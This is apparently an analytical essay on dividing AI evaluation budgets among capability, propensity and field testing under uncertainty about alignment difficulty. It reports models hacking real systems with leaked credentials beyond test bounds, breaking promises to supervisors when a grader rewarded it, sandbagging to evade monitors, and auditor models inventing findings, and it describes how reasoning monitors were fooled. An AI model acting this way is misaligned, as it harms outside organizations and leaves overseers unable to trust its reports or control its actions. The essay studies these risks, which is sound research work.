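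Anthropic's incidents added little evidence about capabilities, since nobody doubted that these models could hack, but they were much more informative about tendencies. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

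The worst case was that of Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database. Investigators tested whether the model had simply been mistaken:

- They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time.
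- They restarted the model just before it committed to the attack, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before.
- They inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since.

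An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. But other evidence changed what the model wrote without changing what it did, so an honest mistake can't explain everything. The experiments are limited because most began partway through the attack, which may exaggerate how readily the model would start one, and because other AI models graded the results.

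Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds, so running the existing audits more times would not have helped. In a new simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The later models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would do so in reality.

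The investigation also tested safeguards. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behavior, but another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning contained emphatic statements that nothing was real. A developer that had measured only how often its models misbehave would not have found this weakness.

Developers can get some of this evidence with little extra work by searching the transcripts of capability tests they have already run. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. But new hacking tests have become harder to run. Models usually take them without cyber safeguards, so testers now need strong isolation and live monitoring.

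### Reasons to keep testing capabilities

After a model crosses a danger threshold, repeating the same test on the same kind of model becomes less useful. Much other capability testing remains useful, and some becomes more useful.

A model that has crossed one threshold may still be below a higher one. The protections Anthropic needs for biology still depend on whether its models can help with novel weapons as well as known ones. According to rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons low in August, with substantial uncertainty. It also rated the risk from automated research low, but less confidently than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. In these two areas, a harder capability test could still change a decision.

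Dangerous capabilities can also be far more advanced in one domain than in another. CSIS points out that hacking takes place entirely on computers and that AI training favors skills that are easy to check, while biological weapons require materials and laboratory work. In a project published in August 2026, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and got 16 that worked out of nearly 300 tested, but they needed expert staff, specially trained models and extensive screening. We can infer little about how close a model is to being dangerous in a laboratory from a finding that it is dangerous in cyberspace, so a company shouldn't cut its biology tests to fund cyber propensity tests.

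Severity matters both before and after a model crosses a threshold. A model that needs a week and $100,000 of computing for each break-in threatens far fewer organizations than one that needs an afternoon and $50. CSIS recommends measuring how much a model changes the speed, scale, reliability and concealment of an attack. These effects can keep growing long after the model passes a yes-or-no threshold.

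Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, it becomes more important to test whether it can defeat its safeguards. Many monitors depend on a model writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from doing so, Astra could still complete many more tasks than earlier models. When asked to underperform on purpose, it could also evade monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If a later model could, the company would have to rely less on reading its reasoning, even if the model behaved well in propensity tests.

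Finally, open-weight models may reach the same level later. Because users can remove these models' safeguards, the only strong argument that a model won't be misused may be that it lacks the dangerous capability. An old test that is no longer informative about Astra could therefore be decisive for an open-weight model. Evaluators should keep such tests and their human baselines, and rerun the tests on each major open-weight release.

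### When to start

The shift toward tendencies and safeguards should begin before a model crosses the threshold, because good propensity tests take time to build and even longer to check. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" cyber risk. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and judged Astra to be Critical about seven months later. A company that began preparing at the first finding would have had about seven months before the second, or 25 days if it had waited until August 7.

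A single test can be quick to write. OpenAI had its test with the off-limits systems ready within six weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. Finding out whether a test predicts real behavior takes longer, because somebody has to compare its results with months of actual use. Writing up the evidence is also slow. Anthropic (2025) piloted the kind of sabotage report it expected to need once a model crossed its threshold for automated research. It stopped collecting evidence on August 20 and finished the report on October 26.

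A simple rule is to start work when the earliest plausible crossing is no further away than the time needed to build the tests, check them and fix the problems they reveal. Suppose building takes three months, checking four and fixing two, for a total of nine. If forecasters expect a crossing in 6 to 18 months, a company that starts now is three months too late to be ready for a crossing at six months, even though the middle of the range is a year away.

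In practice, a good trigger is the point at which ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold starts to depend on judgment. Anthropic (2026) reached this point in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." It had already committed to writing a sabotage report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

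Propensity tests written early can go out of date. For example, tests designed for short tasks did not detect the misbehavior of OpenAI's long-running model. Developers should therefore start with the parts that stay useful longer, such as realistic environments, reliable judges and procedures for comparing tests with real use, and write the specific test scenarios once they have a near-final model to try them on.

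Companies should test a model for misalignment before its first internal use with tools, rather than waiting until its public release, because a model that can break out of its environment can do so while the company is still testing it. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and then restricts their use for an initial period.

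## Do tests of tendencies reveal how hard alignment is?

Alignment tests give a developer information about the model tested, but the developer also wants to know whether the same methods will work on much more capable models. That depends on *alignment difficulty*, which is how much work and new understanding it will take to make very capable AI reliably pursue what people intend. Clean test results are weaker evidence about this than they look, because a model could pass even if alignment is hard in a way that the tests can't detect.

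### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Researchers debating how hard alignment is often use a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, the Apollo program and P versus NP in between. Making steam engines safe took many decades, but engineers could learn from each boiler explosion. The Apollo program was a far larger effort, and its engineers had to anticipate most dangers before a crew flew. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and it was still unsolved after about five decades of work when Olah drew the scale. Money and staff can speed up a project like Apollo, but progress on a problem like P versus NP may depend on a new idea.

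Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) uses the scale to argue that good results so far prove little about future ones. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, considers current models pretty well aligned. He expects developers to succeed at training away misbehavior they can easily detect, and if that were the whole problem, alignment would be no harder than the steam engine. But he thinks the evidence hasn't ruled out the Apollo level, because developers have barely encountered the problems that would make alignment hard.

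One such problem is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. As long as people can read a transcript and tell whether the model misbehaved, they can fix the fault and check the fix. They lose this ability once the model's work is too complex for them to follow. Another problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have already encountered this problem, but in Hubinger's view only in its easy form. The misaligned models they have caught wrote out their plans in their reasoning and mistook staged scenarios for real ones.

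In early 2024 Hubinger estimated how likely three sources of misalignment were to become catastrophic problems:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Larger models still act as predictors, so the estimate falls to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned character | 10–15% | Cases have appeared, but they were easy to detect |
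| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have done little training of this kind |

Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks. For example, training a model to run a business for months would reward it for gathering money and influence. A model that acquired long-term goals this way would have a reason to fake good behavior until its developer deployed it. Training based on results would then stop correcting its goals, because faked good behavior would earn the same reward as sincere good behavior.

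The lower estimate for text prediction shows that good behavior can count as evidence. The theory about text prediction predicted trouble in models that already existed, and the trouble did not appear. The theory about long tasks predicts trouble only after a kind of training that had hardly begun, so the good behavior of models in 2025 was not evidence against it.

### Are well-behaved models a sign that alignment is tractable?

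Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in a comment on Hubinger's essay that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. In his view, an aligned model can help supervise a slightly smarter successor, which can then do the same for the next. He also thinks that models learn a rich concept of good behavior from human text, which later training can build on. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

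Other researchers have become more optimistic too. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected. But he expects a lot to break down once models far exceed human ability. Jan Leike of Anthropic describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" for much the same reason.

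Hubinger accepts that current methods are working, but he doubts that each model can safely supervise the next. If a developer used a misaligned model to design its successor, the model could sabotage the safety research and pass on its own aims without needing to seize control. He adds that if capability grows exponentially, the gap between each model and the next will widen, so the successor will not stay "only slightly smarter". This second point is less certain, because nobody has a scale of intelligence on which equal gaps are equally hard to supervise.

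A far more pessimistic commenter compared Hubinger to early AI researchers who thought a simple pattern-finding program meant they were close to building an artificial scientist. The commenter judged that Claude 3 Opus had come no more than a millionth of the way to humane values. That judgment is about what the model would choose if it had vastly more options, so no test of its present behavior could settle it. The optimists' evidence is also limited, because nearly all of it comes from models that people can still supervise.

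### What clean tests do to each belief

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 30 percent chance that it is hard in a way that tests reveal, and a 20 percent chance that it is hard in a way that tests miss. A developer gives a model ordinary safety training and then tests it. The researcher updates each probability by multiplying it by the chance of the observed result under that possibility, then dividing by the sum of the three products. For a clean result, the sum is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.72.

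| | Starting belief | Chance of clean tests | Belief after clean tests | Belief after failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.9 | 62.5% | 18% |
| Hard but visible | 30% | 0.3 | 12.5% | 75% |
| Hard and hidden | 20% | 0.9 | 25% | 7% |

Clean test results make it more likely that alignment is easy, so optimists are right to count them as evidence. But they also make the hidden case more likely, because they mainly count against the visible one. The easy case stays two and a half times as likely as the hidden one however many clean results of this kind follow, so the probabilities approach about 71 percent for easy and 29 percent for hidden.

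This result depends on giving the easy and hidden cases the same 0.9 chance of a clean result. If a hidden flaw would show up half the time, that chance is 0.5 for the hidden case, and a clean result would lower the probability of the hidden case from 20 to about 16 percent. Much of the dispute is about this number, and some experiments can help estimate it.

A model could pass in the hidden case either because it conceals a flaw, perhaps having recognized the test, or because its training has not produced the flaw yet. Better tests of today's models help only if the flaw already exists. To learn about flaws that have not arisen, researchers have to create them on purpose or study how tendencies change during training.

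### Testing the tests on planted flaws

Model organisms let researchers estimate how often their tests miss a planted flaw. If testers caught 80 percent of hidden flaws, the chance of a clean result in the hidden case would be 0.2 instead of 0.9. The same clean result would then lower the probability of the hidden case from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in the systems that score models' answers, and hid this. Methods from the contest later informed audits of production models, and the researchers released a copy of the flawed model so that others could test their methods on it.

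Later results don't support a detection rate near 80 percent for well-hidden flaws. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench as evidence that production auditing systems largely fail on models hardened against them. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest also did badly.

Auditors can also report problems that don't exist. Rosu and Wang trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models with planted behaviors. Under simple rewards, it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and included models with nothing to find. Haiku then scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and still scored above 99 percent on avoiding false alarms.

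Hubinger wants researchers to build model organisms of the long-task problem next, so they can study it before it arises naturally. He suspects the best evidence that a training method is safe will eventually come from trying it on such models first.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test. Hubinger argues that it won't clearly get better at doing this without thinking about it, so tools that read its internal activity may still work where behavioral tests fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an internal check finds nothing suspicious with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.4 in each of the two hard cases. After the clean behavioral tests above, a clean internal check would raise the probability of the easy case to about 79 percent and lower that of the hidden case to 14 percent. A suspicious result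 would raise the probability of the hidden case to 52 percent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects findings from Anthropic's system cards on how models represent the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, for example during training. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention one and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments it could exploit for reward from those it could not, and did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. These findings show that awareness of the grader can affect behavior, but not that the models would put satisfying the grader above doing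 what their developer wants.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to measure which of the two a model puts first. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. The model would pass an ordinary test, even though it behaves as intended for the wrong reason.

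Whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave alike. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader and another party prefer. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law.
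2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants, say, double quotation marks in code and the leadership wants single ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

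The conflict is essential. In early trials the documents gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others would want the same.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on average, which the team attributes to that version's weak training. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for one, compared with 33 for its unmodified version, and 15 for the other, compared with 2.

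The team then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while the balance among the other parties changed little. Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. It broke the promise in these shares of runs:

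| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it worse. The 9 percent rate is more revealing because the model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who tested only that copy would have recorded an excellent result.

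This is good evidence that training can produce honesty that depends on the grader, as the hidden case requires. It is weaker evidence that alignment is hard. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaved. They also come from a single run, the tasks were mostly short, and researchers could measure the tendency once they knew what to look for.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after similar reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The o3 result may not be general, or the false beliefs may not have taken hold in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous.

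*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends auditing checkpoints during training as well as the model after deployment. Training against misbehavior may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in that situation.

### Why a tendency spreads during training

A trend in one training run doesn't show what the next run will produce. Apollo Research wrote in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Its first priority is now to study how training shapes scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned aims, and its second is to evaluate models for scheming.

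One result of this work is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Earlier accounts were mostly qualitative. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that training favors patterns of thought to the extent that they lead to behavior that gets them selected. By measuring these training pressures, researchers can test such arguments against each other.

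*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its standard form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt at a task shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The first term, selection, spreads a trait if attempts that show it earn more reward. The second, transmission, covers changes (Δz) in the trait itself as training passes it on.

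Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 percent of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If training weights attempts only by success and nothing else changes, the share of attempts with this reasoning rises to 0.06 / 0.51, or about 11.8 percent, after one round. It passes half after 13 rounds, even though nobody intended to reward the reasoning. *Physics of RL* uses a similar toy model to study when reward-seeking should emerge.

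Real training is less predictable. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a model on grade-school math problems for 20 steps and tracked three internal features. Each feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction of selection, but the size and course of the change varied. A developer could therefore use early correlations to decide which traits to watch, but not to forecast how common they will become.

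Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment, unlike a trick for passing one programming test. They doubt that training on more kinds of tasks, a standard remedy for narrow bad habits, would be enough to remove reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model can score just as well as an aligned one. A developer could investigate by varying the mix of tasks between training runs and measuring the grader gap in each. If a theory of training correctly predicted the results, that would be better evidence about future models than another clean test of the current one.

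### What capability trends and field data add

Capability tests help interpret tendency tests that find no misbehavior, though they don't measure how hard alignment is. If a model fails every time testers ask it to hide its aims from their monitors, concealment is an unlikely explanation for its good behavior. This reassurance is already weakening, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to.

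As models become more capable, the conditions that Hubinger worried would bring hard alignment problems are getting closer. In November 2025 he wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. By July 2026 the latest models matched or beat the experts who write and grade many biology benchmarks, and OpenAI's staff had used a model that could work alone for very long periods. But when that model misbehaved, its written reasoning described an attempt to get around a scanner. The misbehavior therefore fits his description of the easy problems, although OpenAI's earlier tests had missed it.

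Optimists assume that developers learn from their failures, which requires noticing them. Field data can test this assumption. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's models broke into a real organization's systems, which Anthropic discovered only when it searched old test records at least six months later. With delays that long, a developer may train several new models before it learns what went wrong with an old one. Companies could record how long each failure goes unnoticed and whether the fix still works in the next model.

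Hubinger also recommends evaluating models on real data from AI researchers' use of them, because a model sabotaging their research could corrupt the work of aligning later models. He expects models will eventually recognize even these tests, since past work differs systematically from future work. Until then, realistic tests make it harder for a model to sabotage research without first being caught in testing.

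## How should the division change with beliefs about alignment difficulty?

Developers and funders have to divide their budgets before anyone knows how hard alignment is, and AI researchers disagree about it. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 36 percent of respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, another 21 percent thought it was much harder, and the rest did not think it was harder. A sensible budget must therefore allow for three possibilities: alignment is easy, it is hard but the flaws are visible, or it is hard and the flaws are hidden.

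### What each case calls for

If alignment is easy, ordinary safety training makes even very capable models do roughly what people intend. Criminals can still misuse these models, and employers can adopt them in ways that make people lose jobs or skills. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands Olah's scale into ten steps, notes that the danger of misusing a powerful aligned AI doesn't depend on how hard it was to align. Misuse is therefore a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. If misuse and social harm contribute 4 units of risk, for example, they make up 80 percent of the total when misalignment contributes 1 unit, but only 20 percent when it contributes 16. An evaluation budget for the easy case should put the most money into field measurement, and its capability tests should concentrate on what criminals could do with a model.

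If alignment is hard but failures are visible, training often goes wrong, and developers can use tests to find the failures. They then change the training and test again in new situations. Propensity tests are most valuable in this case because their results determine what developers fix next.

If alignment is hard and its failures are hidden, ordinary behavior scores mislead. *Ten Levels* assumes that, after its third step, a model that understands its situation and earns perfect human feedback has probably learned to deceive the people giving it. Running more of the same tests on such a model adds very little information. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims should be conjectures that have to survive severe tests, rather than summaries of observed successes; a test is not severe if a dangerous model would pass it 90 percent of the time.

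When misalignment is hidden, funding for propensity evaluations should go to checking the tests themselves, for example with planted flaws, tools that read the model's internal activity, and comparisons with real use. Evaluators should vary these checks because different checks can miss the same flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, so researchers have to rely on proxies whose errors are correlated. If three checks each miss a hidden flaw 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it in 2.7 percent of cases. If they always miss the same flaws, all three miss it in 30 percent of cases.

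Capability thresholds also matter more in the hidden case, as grounds for stopping. A developer that can't trust its models' good behavior can still commit to stopping at a certain level of ability, without proof of misalignment, unless it has evidence that a misaligned model would be unlikely to produce. Such a rule can fail if the model sandbags, and it comes too late for thresholds that models have already crossed. It also depends on somebody being willing to stop, since otherwise even an accurate warning may change nothing. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists the ability to restrain capabilities, along with risk evaluation and progress in safety, as the three factors that civilization needs for success.

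### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the same uncertainty and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI. This scenario is more extreme than the hard and hidden case, which might still have a solution.

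Anthropic proposed a portfolio of research to cover optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for alignment difficulty. The portfolio separates work that makes models safer from work that finds out how safe they are. Work of the latter kind demonstrates that the models are safe in the optimistic scenario and provides the evidence for halting development in the pessimistic one. Anthropic expected its own research to matter most in the intermediate scenario.

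Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and "merely very difficult" with it. It concluded that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not.

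This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it places the burden of proof on optimists. But *Core views* doesn't say how much money each kind of work should get or what evidence would change those amounts, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has followed the plan. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because in the pessimistic scenario it would have to argue against developing its own products.

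### A small model of the budget

A simple calculation shows how beliefs could translate into shares of a budget. Let x be the share that each target receives, and let w be a weight for how much that target matters. If returns are logarithmic, then

value = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃

Each doubling of spending on a target adds the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The next dollar on a target is worth w/x, where w is the target's weight and x is the amount already spent on it. The best division makes this ratio equal for all three targets, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would help. If the weights add up to 100 percent, each target's best share of the budget equals its weight. Someone unsure which case is true should average each target's weight across the cases, counting each case in proportion to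 its probability.

Logarithmic returns have some theoretical support. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a research field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, and people solve the easiest first, each doubling of total effort solves a similar number of problems and brings a similar benefit. The rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It could fail for both reasons in research on tests for hidden misalignment, because the field is young and one reliable method might be worth more than everything else in it.

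The weights below are illustrative. The "optimist" gives the easy, visible and hidden cases probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the "pessimist" gives them 20, 30 and 50 percent.

| | Capability | Propensity | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights if alignment is easy | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Weights if it is hard but visible | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| Weights if it is hard and hidden | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Optimist's best shares | 33% | 35.5% | 31.5% |
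| Pessimist's best shares | 37.5% | 43% | 19.5% |

For example, the optimist's field share is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 31.5 percent. The pessimist moves 12 points out of field measurement, mostly into propensity.

The optimist and the pessimist differ more in how they divide the propensity money than in how much they spend on propensity overall. If all the propensity money justified by the hidden case goes to checking the tests and the rest goes to ordinary behavior tests, the optimist spends 26.5 percent of the budget on ordinary tests and 9 percent on checks, while the pessimist spends 20.5 percent on ordinary tests and 22.5 percent on checks. A pessimist should therefore spend more on propensity overall but less on ordinary behavior tests.

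Beliefs could also affect the total budget, since a pessimist who thinks the danger is greater may want to spend more on every kind of evaluation. If the pessimist's budget were 62 percent larger than the optimist's, the two would spend the same dollar amount on field measurement, even though the pessimist gives it a smaller share.

### How much a wrong division costs

The pessimist's division is not very costly for the optimist. In this model, a poor division has the same effect as a smaller budget divided perfectly, and the fraction of the budget that remains is the product, over the three targets, of

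(actual share / best share)^(best share)

An optimist who used the pessimist's shares would expect to lose the equivalent of 4 percent of the budget. Two funders who disagree about alignment could therefore agree on a common division without either losing much.

Planning for only one case is much more expensive. If a developer divides its money 30/20/50 because it is sure that alignment is easy, and alignment turns out to be hard and hidden, the mistake is equivalent to losing 32 percent of the budget. The optimist's mixed division would lose the equivalent of 12 percent in the hidden case and 8 to 10 percent in the other two.

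These losses depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but has modeled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell as diminishing more slowly. In that model the next dollar is worth w/x^η, with η = 0.375 instead of 1, so the best shares are proportional to w^(1/η). With the same average weights, the pessimist's shares become about 38, 55 and 7 percent. Field measurement loses almost two-thirds of its share, with no change in beliefs about alignment, because more slowly diminishing returns favor concentrating the money.

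The calculation also assumes that evaluation is equally useful in each case. Anthropic considered the stakes of its own work much lower in the optimistic scenario, because catastrophic safety failures would be unlikely whatever it did. If evaluation prevents three times as much harm in each of the hard cases as in the easy one, the optimist's probabilities, weighted by harm prevented, become 25, 45 and 30 percent. The best shares are then about 35, 43 and 22 percent, which is close to the pessimist's division. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can therefore still have good reason to budget for the hard cases.

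### Easy alignment can still end badly

Hubinger expects developers to cope if alignment is easy, but concedes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that they could still fail. A more worried view is that even a problem as easy as the steam engine can kill people if engineers get only one try. Early steam engines were stationary and pumped water, so they didn't need brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot reportedly left brakes off the steam-powered vehicle he built in 1769 and drove it into a wall. He could have fixed this easily, but an AI developer might not get the chance if its mistake let a superintelligent system escape its control.

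Suppose a developer aligns one model and uses the same methods on a far more capable successor. The methods fail in a way that a few weeks of adjustment would fix, but the new model passes the old tests and gets out before anyone notices. Or suppose the developer knows what to do but skips some of it because a competitor is about to release a model. In both cases alignment is technically easy, and the failure comes from speed or carelessness.

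It is uncertain how often a developer would get only one try. The models that broke into real systems in 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, and their developers had time to investigate, but those models were still weak enough for people to stop. The argument about haste does not assume superintelligence. Anthropic, for example, already had biological filters, but they failed to cover some of its contractors.

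This view supports putting more effort into capability and propensity in the easy case than the model assumes. Developers would need to repeat behavior tests on every new model, and use capability tests to notice when a model is much more capable than any on which their methods have worked. Suppose the optimist accepts this and cuts the field weight in the easy case from 50 to 30, dividing the other 70 points in the old proportions. The best shares become 39, 39.5 and 21.5 percent. This brings the optimist within four points of the pessimist on every target without changing any probabilities.

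### Resilience if alignment is hard

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would probably object to the low weights the model gives field measurement in the hard cases. They favor a broad portfolio of defenses that includes alignment as only one part, and they say the most neglected part is resilience, society's capacity to withstand shocks and limit damage. They expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's success or failure at alignment won't determine whether hospitals, banks and courts have to cope with dangerous uses of AI.

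Kapoor and colleagues' new research organization plans to measure specific benefits and harms and to study disruption in labor markets. It will also test capabilities on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. In the organization's first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a different kind of capability testing as well as more field measurement.

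The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) shows how field research could help before a disaster. It proposes assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, partly because pre-release tests of a model predict risk poorly. An assessment might look at how quickly hospitals patch their software, or whether they can treat patients while their computers are down. Such findings are useful whether an attack comes from a criminal or an AI system acting by itself. Funders may also be growing more interested, since the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that AI needs a "resilience ecosystem" like the layers of protection that made electricity safe.

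If resilience does as much good in the hidden case as Kapoor and colleagues' view suggests, the field weight in that case might be 30 instead of 10, with capability and propensity at 35 each. The pessimist's best field share would then rise from 19.5 to 29.5 percent, almost the optimist's original share.

That weight is defensible if misaligned systems cause damage that institutions can absorb, such as outages or theft, but less so if a misaligned system could defeat any institution that tried to contain it. Kapoor and colleagues think that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Someone who doubts this has less reason to rely on resilience. The right weight therefore depends on how powerful one expects future AI to be, as well as on how difficult one expects alignment to be.

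### What the model leaves out

The budget model adds up three separate values, so an extra dollar of propensity testing is worth the same whether or not anyone has measured capabilities. But a propensity finding often needs a capability baseline. If every $3 of propensity testing requires $1 of baselines, the pessimist, who puts 43 percent of the budget into propensity testing, must also spend about 14 percent on baselines, before any spending on danger thresholds. The budget model also leaves out tests of external safeguards such as filters, which become important once an AI system has crossed a threshold.

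Many kinds of measurement also have a minimum useful size. Suppose an outside group has $200,000 and the smallest informative trial with people costs $100,000. Under the optimist's shares, the group would spend $63,000 on field measurement, which is too little for the trial, so it should run either one trial or none.

Beliefs will also change, sometimes faster than budgets can. The clean test results in the earlier worked update change the optimist's probabilities to 62.5, 12.5 and 25 percent, while failed tests would change them to about 18, 75 and 7 percent.

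| Optimist's best shares | Capability | Ordinary propensity tests | Checks on those tests | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 33% | 26.5% | 9% | 31.5% |
| After clean tests | 34% | 19% | 11% | 36% |
| After failed tests | 31% | 45% | 3% | 21% |

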